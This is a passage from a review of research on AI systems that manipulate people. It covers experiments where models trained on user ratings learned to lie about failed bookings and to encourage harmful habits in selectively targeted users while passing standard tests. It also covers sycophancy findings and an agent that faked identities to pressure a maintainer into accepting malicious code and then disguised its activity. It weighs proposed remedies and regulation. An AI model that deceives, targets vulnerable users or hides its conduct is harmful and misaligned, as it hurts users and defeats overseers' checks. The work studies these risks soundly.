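The model learned harmful behaviour within a few training cycles. In one setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. It learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted approval for habits such as gambling, heavy drinking or theft, and the model learned to encourage those habits. A short planning horizon did not prevent this, since training counted ratings over only one or two replies.

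Not all real users would reward encouragement of harmful habits. In a further experiment, only 2% of users did, and notes attached to each conversation described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in this group while giving everyone else suitable advice.

An invented example shows why training can favour such targeting. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If a user is susceptible with probability p, the expected rating is 2 + 7p for encouragement and 8 − 4p for sound advice, so encouragement scores higher only when p is above 6/11, or about 55%. Without information about the user, p is 2%, and sound advice scores far higher. But if every susceptible user and only 1% of the others show some sign, such as a phrase in their notes,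 p is 67% for a user who shows it, and training favours encouragement. A model that could identify susceptible users perfectly would raise its average rating only from 7.92 to 8.02, so its developers might never notice the change.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up to three quarters of it. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it changed the form of the deception. The model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began steering users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip.

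Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, and they showed none for the model that targeted 2% of users. Adding safety examples improved the test scores in cases where the harmful behaviour remained.

These experiments show that such behaviour can develop, but not how often it does. Language models played all the users and produced all the ratings, and some settings were unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a study by Wen and others as evidence from real people. In it, training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers to factual and coding questions.

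In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI later said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. The episode fits the mechanism that Williams and colleagues had simulated, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The updated model also flattered users in general rather than learning to single out a susceptible few.

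### What do real conversations show?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on four levels from "none" to "severe".

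The researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or does afterwards. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Milder cases were more common, especially when people discussed relationships. About 8% of conversations about relationships showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

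Some conversations also contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some came to believe in elaborate conspiracies after Claude endorsed their suspicions, and ended relationships or sent accusing messages. Others sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, and soon regretted it because the words did not feel like their own.

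The rates are rough estimates. Over 95% of the automated ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this counts a "severe" rating as a match when the human chose "moderate". Severe cases are also so rare that small error rates matter. If the system wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two thirds of the cases it rated severe would be mistakes. On the other hand, Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as probable minimums, because people who regret acting on Claude's advice may never return to say so. The study covered a single company's product, and two of its four authors work for that company. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show what people would have believed or done without Claude.

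Few of these cases look like deliberate steering. Excessive agreement was the most common cause of distorted beliefs, ahead of outright invention. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it, and built on it. Claude may have weakened their judgement by agreeing with them, but the study did not test whether it had a hidden goal, and the results can be explained without one. The worst of these conversations could count as manipulation if the term is defined by its effect on judgement, but not if it requires intent.

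Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also higher when people had apparently adopted a false belief, but lower when they had acted against their values, perhaps because many of those people had already expressed regret. Training directly on such ratings could therefore reward a chatbot for distorting beliefs, as long as users do not notice.

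Developers usually train a chatbot with a preference model, a program that learns from human judgements to score replies. The researchers tested one designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best. Selecting from more replies made little difference to how often the chosen one was disempowering. The preference model did not strongly reward disempowering replies, as raw ratings might, but it did not discourage them either.

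### An agent that pressured a software maintainer

In July 2026, an agent tried to deceive a real person during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and was working on a cybersecurity task with open internet access. It tried to add malicious code to a public software project, which required a human maintainer's approval. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged its proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

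The maintainer refused, but the incident is still clearer evidence of attempted manipulation than anything in the Claude conversations, because the agent misrepresented who was speaking in order to get a particular decision. According to AISI, nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone.

AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and does not know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The maintainer faced real pressure, but AISI is unsure whether the agent understood that it was dealing with a real person or thought that the maintainer was part of a fictional test.

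### Is there a model of the person behind the behaviour?

A language agent could come to manipulate someone in at least three ways. It might forecast how the person would react to each possible message, as Cicero did, and choose the message with the best result. Training might have rewarded it for treating certain kinds of people in certain ways, so that it does this without forecasting their reactions as it writes. Or it might repeat manipulative tactics that are common in human writing, regardless of who is reading. Removing an explicit forecast would prevent only the first kind of manipulation.

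The persuasion trials give little reason to think that models need to understand the individual to persuade them. In the 2025 trials, tailoring messages to each person probably added less to persuasion than training or instructions did. In the first two 2026 experiments, the AI was significantly more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of the 49 participant groups compared. Presenting many relevant claims seems to work on most people.

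Sabour and colleagues report that their chatbot with tactics used different ones for different topics. It tried to make people feel good in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about money, and it used urgency ten times as often when discussing money. They interpret this as adapting to people's vulnerabilities, but imitating how people usually talk about each topic would produce the same pattern, since deadlines are more common in sales talk than in messages of comfort. A better test would keep the topic the same and vary the person. If the chatbot chose different tactics for an anxious buyer and a confident one, and the tactics worked less well when swapped, imitation would not be enough to explain its behaviour.

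An experiment by Williams and colleagues comes closer to ruling out imitation. They removed the descriptions of users as gullible, leaving favourite colour as the only way to tell who was susceptible. The susceptible half liked red and the other half liked blue. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described susceptible users as gullible. Human writing doesn't single out people who like red for this kind of encouragement, so the model must have learned whom to target from the ratings, even if it took its wording from human text.

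In another version, both groups of users sent identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. It had evidently learned to predict from people's reactions how they would rate it.

Neither result shows that the model forecasts anything. It could have learned a fixed rule, such as encouraging anyone who likes red. Researchers could test this by introducing a user who likes red but has just reacted badly to encouragement. A model with a fixed rule would keep encouraging the user, while one that forecasts reactions should change its approach at once. A model that changes its approach might still be following a learned rule about angry replies, so researchers would also need to try reactions that never occurred in training.

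When Williams and colleagues let the model reason before replying, it sometimes wrote about deceiving users for their own good. This written reasoning is not necessarily direct evidence of manipulation, because it may not reflect what actually produces a reply. It also tended to justify whatever behaviour training had rewarded, even when this meant misreading the facts about the user.

Claude's excessive agreement doesn't require a forecast either, since a system can agree with whatever a person has just said. One could test this by having two people make the same doubtful claim to Claude, one wanting reassurance and the other open to correction. If Claude agreed equally with both, it would probably be following a habit. If it corrected only the second person, it would be using some information about them, though it might simply be doing what each person asked.

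The agent in AISI's test showed the strongest signs of planning around particular people, because it researched the maintainers and changed its behaviour after a challenge. But it could have copied the old trick of using fake accounts to vouch for one's own work. Researchers could repeat the task with simulated maintainers. If the agent still created fake identities when approval was automatic, it would probably be copying a known tactic. If it created them only when a maintainer blocked its work, and chose different forms of pressure for different maintainers, that would be much better evidence that it was predicting how each one would respond.

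## Can an agent use human responses without manipulating people?

If an agent manipulates people by forecasting their reactions, the simplest remedy is to prevent it from making those forecasts. Other proposals let the agent keep its model of people but change its incentives for using it, or forbid certain techniques and outcomes. Blocking all influence would also prevent useful actions, such as a self-driving car edging into traffic or an app reminding someone to take his tablets.

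### Keeping people out of the model

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant urged researchers to put more effort into AI systems that work well without human models. They used "human models" to include anything that learns people's preferences or imitates how they think and behave. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical kind of AI that could handle most intellectual tasks.

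One of Kumar and Garrabrant's arguments is that a system is harder to audit if it has learned what people find convincing. Suppose planners ask an AI system to design a city's transit network. They test it on invented cities, and its designs look good and come with persuasive evidence. Those designs are probably good if the system has never learned what persuades people, but otherwise it may have found designs that only look good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests, which makes a high score weaker evidence of how well she knows the subject.

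Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the system's designs are sound, and auditors approve 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. An approved design is then sound with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the system learns to make unsound designs look right, so that auditors approve 80% of those, that probability falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. Planners then learn almost nothing from an approval, because 50% of the designs were sound to begin with.

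Avoiding human models does not entirely remove this problem, because developers who reject flawed designs and repair the system will tend to end up with a version whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this effect weaker because it occurs only when developers change the system, whereas a system that models its auditors can exploit their blind spots in every design.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If programmers accidentally reverse the sign of an objective, a system built to solve puzzles would fail to solve them, but one built to satisfy human preferences might work against those preferences. A faulty system with a good psychological model could also predict which mistakes people are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook. They conclude that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space".

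The petition forecasters give this claim some support, since the calibrated one and the one that exaggerated could have differed only in whether training counted the forecast's own effect. But modelling people is close to manipulating them only when something in the system selects its outputs for their effect on people. A program that predicts how many passengers will use each bus stop also models people, and a bug in it is more likely to leave them waiting than to deceive them.

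Kumar and Garrabrant concede that their proposal would be hard to carry out. A transit network is for people, so even describing the task reveals something about them, and an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever made it. People also tend to omit things they care about from explicit instructions, and a system that knows nothing about people cannot infer what is missing.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the proposal would also rule out supervising how a system reasons, which could make the system much safer. A supervised system would probably learn about its supervisors in order to satisfy them. Shah also expected a system without human models to struggle with many useful tasks, including ones that serve human goals. Garrabrant argued that manipulation and badly supervised reasoning are separate risks, and that avoiding human models deserved some effort because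 so few researchers were working on it. Shah did favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

Developers have largely lost the option of building the most widely used AI systems without human models. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop such models than one trained on human text and video. Language agents start from models trained on human text, so they learn a great deal about people before anyone gives them a task. Developers can still avoid human models in narrower systems, such as a program that searches for mathematical proofs.

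Developers of a language agent can at most withhold information about the individual user, and even this may not work. When Williams and colleagues gave susceptible users and other users the same opening messages, the model learned to tell the two groups apart by their replies.

### Shortening the horizon

An agent that plans only one step ahead has no reason to accept a lower reward now for influence that increases its reward later. In the conspiracy example, a system maximising real-time reward over one step leaves Bob alone, while one that plans three steps ahead converts him. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing preferences, trace this to two effects of a short horizon. Influence may take more steps than the agent has in training, so the agent can never carry it out. Or the agent may be able to influence someone but have too little time left to benefit, as in Bob's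 case.

Both effects also rule out good influence. A tutor that plans one exercise ahead has no reason to set a hard problem today that will make next week's lesson easier, and cannot plan to teach an idea that takes ten lessons.

A short horizon can also give an agent an incentive to influence people, because it leaves out the later downsides, as with clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations partly to avoid clickbait.

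In some settings, no planning horizon is safe. Suppose a news site makes a new plan at each visit. It earns 2 from a trusting reader for an ordinary story and 4 for clickbait. The reader loses trust two visits after first seeing clickbait, and the site earns 1 from every visit from then on.

- Looking one visit ahead, the site shows clickbait, because 4 is more than 2.
- Looking two visits ahead, it still starts with clickbait. Clickbait twice earns 8, while an ordinary story followed by clickbait earns 6.
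- Looking three visits ahead, it starts with an ordinary story. Clickbait every time earns 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, while one ordinary story followed by clickbait twice earns 10. Because the site replans at each visit, it keeps putting the clickbait off.

If this site also has readers like Bob, it will convert them once it looks three or more visits ahead. A horizon of one or two visits protects them but produces the clickbait that longer horizons avoid.

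It can also be hard to tell whether a system is really short-sighted, as Krueger and colleagues' unit tests showed. A short horizon doesn't help when harmful behaviour is rewarded immediately, as it was for the model that Williams and colleagues trained on users' ratings. The theorem on myopic agents isn't reassuring either, because an agent can show people clickbait without a world model.

### Removing the motive but keeping the model

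Farquhar and colleagues propose letting an agent know how it affects people but giving it no credit for certain effects. Consider again the system that shows people political or apolitical posts. Its choice of post affects clicks in two ways:

posts → clicks

posts → opinion → clicks

The opinion is the delicate part of the situation. A *path-specific objective* counts the effect of the posts along the top path and leaves out the effect that passes through the user's opinion. Let U(a, Z) be the number of clicks from posts a when the user's opinion is Z. Ordinary training looks for the posts that maximise

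U(a, Z after a).

A path-specific objective instead looks for the posts that maximise

U(a, Z after ā),

where ā is a default action. The agent is scored as though the user's opinion had developed as it would have after the default. With some invented numbers:

| Posts | Clicks if opinion develops as it would by default | Clicks once the posts have changed the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 5 | 9 |
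| Apolitical | 6 | 6 |

Ordinary training favours political posts by 9 clicks to 6, while the path-specific objective favours apolitical posts by 6 to 5. The agent may still know that political posts would change the user, but it no longer gets any reward for using that knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea in a simple simulated world, where an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10. An agent scored as though the person were still on the path expects to earn 0 from the short route, so it takes the long one.

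The researchers then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. Sometimes it pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short way, because the objective lets it respond to changes that have already happened. They regard this flexibility as an advantage in many cases. The result also shows a limit of removing the agent's motive to push people in, which doesn't give it a reason to help them out.

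#### What would have happened without the agent?

The result depends on the default, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose one. Designers can simulate how the person would have developed under a policy they trust. They can assume a rule for how people change on their own. Or they can freeze the person's present state, which makes sense only if they expect little change. The default must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have a motive to manipulate the person.

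A bad default can undo the benefit. Suppose the company uses its previous recommender as the trusted policy, and that recommender had already made users more political. Such a user might click on 9 political posts and only 4 apolitical ones. The new system would have no incentive to change users' opinions, but it would still show political posts because they match the opinions the previous recommender produced.

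The path-specific effect is also difficult to estimate. When a decision has consequences over several steps, experiments alone cannot reveal the effect, because no one can observe a person whose opinion developed as if she had seen the default posts while everything else about her developed as if she had seen the others. Designers can calculate the effect in a simulator or approximate it by making further assumptions.

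Farquhar and colleagues also used the simulated news site from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They treated readers' interests as delicate, but their loyalty to the site as something the recommender could fairly try to win. All three kinds of default slowed the drift in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

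However, path-specific objectives did not stop the drift. Even random recommendations changed the simulated readers' interests, because the readers came to like whatever they saw, and an accurate recommender showed them the same topics more often. The method is therefore safe only for things that accidental influence is unlikely to harm, which Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*. They compare something stable but delicate to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people are already influenced from many directions, but do not test this.

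Designers also have to decide which effects are delicate, and blocking too many makes an agent useless. If they treated everything about a driver's reaction as delicate, a merging car would be scored as though she would drive the way she does when it stays in its lane. It would then wait, like the car with a plan-independent forecast. A useful score would count her slowing down because she sees the car moving over, but not because the car has tricked her into thinking it is out of control. Separating these effects requires a causal model of what she believes as well as what she does.

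### Penalising changes in preferences

A path-specific objective removes a system's incentive to change people's preferences, but it doesn't prevent changes that occur as side effects. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to limit preference changes whether or not the system aims at them. They want designers to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it, and to penalise changes that look suspicious.

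The prediction starts with records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs probabilities for the user's current preferences, u. It has to predict the next choice x from a list of items s through those preferences:

P(x | s, history) = Σ P(x | s, u) P(u | history), summed over the possible preferences u.

The designers supply the first factor, a rule for how people choose given their preferences, and the network learns the second. To test a new recommender, they let it pick a list, then they sample a choice from the formula, add the list and the choice to the history, and repeat. This forecasts how the user's preferences would develop.

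Hidden causes are less of a problem in these records than in recorded traffic, because developers can keep the data that a recommender uses to pick its lists. The network still has to predict reactions to sequences of items that earlier recommenders may never have shown.

Designers then need to decide which changes are suspicious. Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted preferences with two reference points. One is the preferences the user had at the start. The other is the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. The system's objective becomes

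value by present preferences + ν₁ · value by initial preferences + ν₂ · value by natural preferences,

where ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the reference points count. A system that changes people so that they enjoy its content earns less if their former selves would have disliked it.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever was most convenient. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy and gave a recommender an incentive to shift users towards those tastes. The table gives the total value over each user's visits, averaged over 1,000 runs. In these runs, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and all three terms had equal weight.

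| Recommender | By present preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender engaged users most and drove their preferences into one small region. The short-horizon recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both reference points, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but it might matter to a company that sells advertising.

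The higher sums are weak evidence by themselves, because the penalised recommenders trained on that sum. The more informative result is that the penalty still worked when a recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users. Its sum on the simulated users was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

The learned model was less reliable as a warning system. It estimated a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender trained on it, more than twice the true figure, but was almost correct for the penalised one. It therefore ranked the two in the right order but greatly underestimated how far the harmful one departed from the reference points. Designers who used such a model to check whether a recommender stayed within some limit might approve one that exceeded it.

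Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built the simulation to reward manipulation, and that real preferences may change in more complicated ways. They also accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete, so the penalty will discourage some welcome ones. For example, it would penalize a recommender that led a listener to love opera if she had disliked opera at the start and random music would not have changed her mind. Random recommendations also only roughly approximate life without a recommender, where people ask friends, browse shelves and look for what they want.

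### Using influence to keep people safe

In *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya (2025), by contrast, wants robots to influence people deliberately, in ways that make working together safer and more efficient. The danger is that a robot counts on someone to move out of the way and the person does not.

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, by Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, addresses this danger with a method called SLIDE. A robot arm and a person each reach for one of four objects on a table, two mugs and two bottles, without knowing which one the other wants. If the robot reaches for a bottle, the person may switch to a mug, leaving the robot room. But if the person keeps reaching for the same bottle, the two may collide.

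The method treats the encounter as a game in which the robot tries to reach an object safely and the person tries to prevent it. Let x be the current situation, including the robot's beliefs about the person. The number g(x) is positive when the two collide, and l(x) is zero or negative when the robot has reached an object. The value of a situation is

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), minₐ maxₕ V(x′) } },

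where a is the robot's action, h is the person's and x′ is the next situation. The innermost part assumes that the robot picks the best action it can and that the person then makes the worst possible move for it. If V(x) is zero or less, the robot can reach an object without a collision even so.

A robot that guards against every move a person might make is slow, because it stays back until the person is well clear. SLIDE reduces the number of moves the robot has to guard against. A network predicts what the person is likely to do given the robot's plan, and the robot allows for every likely move under every intention that is not too improbable. If the network predicts with confidence that the person will go for a mug when the robot reaches for a bottle, the robot can ignore most moves towards the bottle. If the prediction is uncertain, the robot still guards against those moves and keeps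 a way to avoid the person.

Pandya and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials with each of five controllers. The simulated person preferred a different type of object from the robot's.

| Controller | Collisions | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Simple safety rule | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Guards against any move | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
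| Guards against moves in a plan-independent forecast | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE finished 24% sooner than the controller with a plan-independent forecast. Its collision rate was slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. When the simulated person never changed their mind, SLIDE collided in 1.8% of trials, because it detected that its influence was not working and switched to another object. When the person always went for the object they thought the robot was targeting, the rate rose to 3.8%. The network was trained on examples of people who avoid the robot's choice, so it sometimes ruled out what this person did.

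The experiments had no human participants, and the training data came from the same rules that governed the simulated person. A network trained on recordings of real people could overestimate how readily they give way, as in the traffic example with courteous and hurried drivers. The robot would then rule out human moves that it needed to guard against. Until somebody tests the method with people, the results mainly show that planning for influence need not make a robot much less safe when its predictions are roughly right.

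SLIDE protects people from collisions but not from manipulation. If a person who wanted the bottle ends up with a mug, the calculation still counts that as a success. SLIDE also allows feints. The robot would have no reason to avoid reaching towards one object and then taking another if this got the person out of the way safely.

The same gap matters more for language agents. Pandya's thesis extends the approach to them by defining safety as avoiding failures in the outside world, such as an overspent budget or a car crash. The agent learns to write messages that lead the conversation to a safe outcome. But an agent could keep a shopper within budget either by explaining the cost or by falsely claiming an item had sold out. To rule out the lie, designers would have to count false beliefs as failures too, and the agent would have to estimate what the shopper believes.

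### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some AI manipulation since February 2025. The ban does not refer to how a system works inside. It applies when

1. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision;
3. this leads someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
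4. the decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban does not cover a merging car that nudges into a lane, because the car does not impair the other driver's judgement. The chatbots that Sabour and colleagues told to promote harmful financial choices would come much closer to breaking the ban if they advised real customers. A system that changed Bob's opinions without leading him to any harmful decision would probably be legal.

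The words "or effect" mean a company cannot escape the ban just by showing that it meant no harm. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission also recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or by exploiting the human feedback it trains on, without anyone intending it to. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's ability to decide for themselves. The guidelines are not binding, and courts ultimately decide what the Act means.

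The requirement that someone would otherwise have decided differently raises the same difficulty as choosing a default for a path-specific objective. In Sabour and colleagues' trial, harmful financial choices were roughly half as common with the helpful chatbot as with the manipulative ones. About half of the harmful switches might therefore have happened anyway, and a customer could not easily prove which half they were in. The Act also covers distortion of a group's behaviour. A randomised comparison could show this much more clearly, but an authority would need the company's data or its own experiment.

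A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again where this distorts behaviour and causes significant harm. These grounds match how people usually think about vulnerable groups, but a model can learn to target people by signs that no legislator would list. The model that encouraged harmful habits in users who liked red was exploiting a weakness, but liking red is not one of the grounds in the Act. An authority would have to show that the users were vulnerable for one of the listed reasons, or else rely on the general ban.

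### How AI companies treat manipulation

AI companies disagree about whether manipulation is one of the severe risks their safety frameworks should cover. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a dangerous capability requires stronger safeguards. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products and investigations of misuse.

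Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues found a mismatch between manipulation attempts and their effects, which suggests it will be hard to tell when a model has reached this threshold.

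Anthropic's document describing how its model Claude should behave also includes a rule about means. Claude should change people's beliefs only in legitimate ways, such as by offering evidence and sound arguments, and should treat any reluctance to be open about its influence as a warning sign. This rule could cover flattery and other everyday influence that a threshold for severe harm would miss, but it is harder to verify because it depends on what training has taught the model. The warning sign could miss the excessive agreement that Sharma and colleagues found, which need not involve any hidden aim.

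The EU also puts some pressure on developers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed it. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

### Comparing the proposals

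| Proposal | What the agent may know about people | What it may pursue | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human model | As little as possible | Tasks defined without reference to people's preferences | Auditors whose judgement the system has not learned to predict |
| Short horizon | Anything | The result of its next step or two | Developers, who must test that training really keeps it short-sighted |
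| Path-specific objective | Anything | Reward that does not depend on changing delicate things | Designers, who choose what is delicate and what the default is |
| Penalty on preference change | How preferences react to what it recommends | Engagement, as long as people's other likely selves would value the content too | Developers, using a learned model of users before release |
| Influence-aware safe control | Likely reactions to its plan | Its goal, if it can still avoid the listed failures | The controller at each step, against failures that designers have listed |
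| EU ban | Anything | Anything, except by banned techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | National authorities and courts |
| Company policies | Anything | Whatever the company's rules allow | Mostly the company itself |

Some of these proposals could address problems that others leave open. A path-specific objective does not prevent side effects, but designers could use the estimates of Carroll and colleagues to check before release whether a recommender would change people by accident. Those estimates would probably also be more reliable for a system with no incentive to change its users, because the learned model made its largest errors on a recommender that had one. SLIDE could limit the physical risks of a robot's influence, and a rule against deception could limit the methods it uses to influence people. But each combination would need more than one model of people,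 and designers who built them all from the same records would repeat their mistakes in each.
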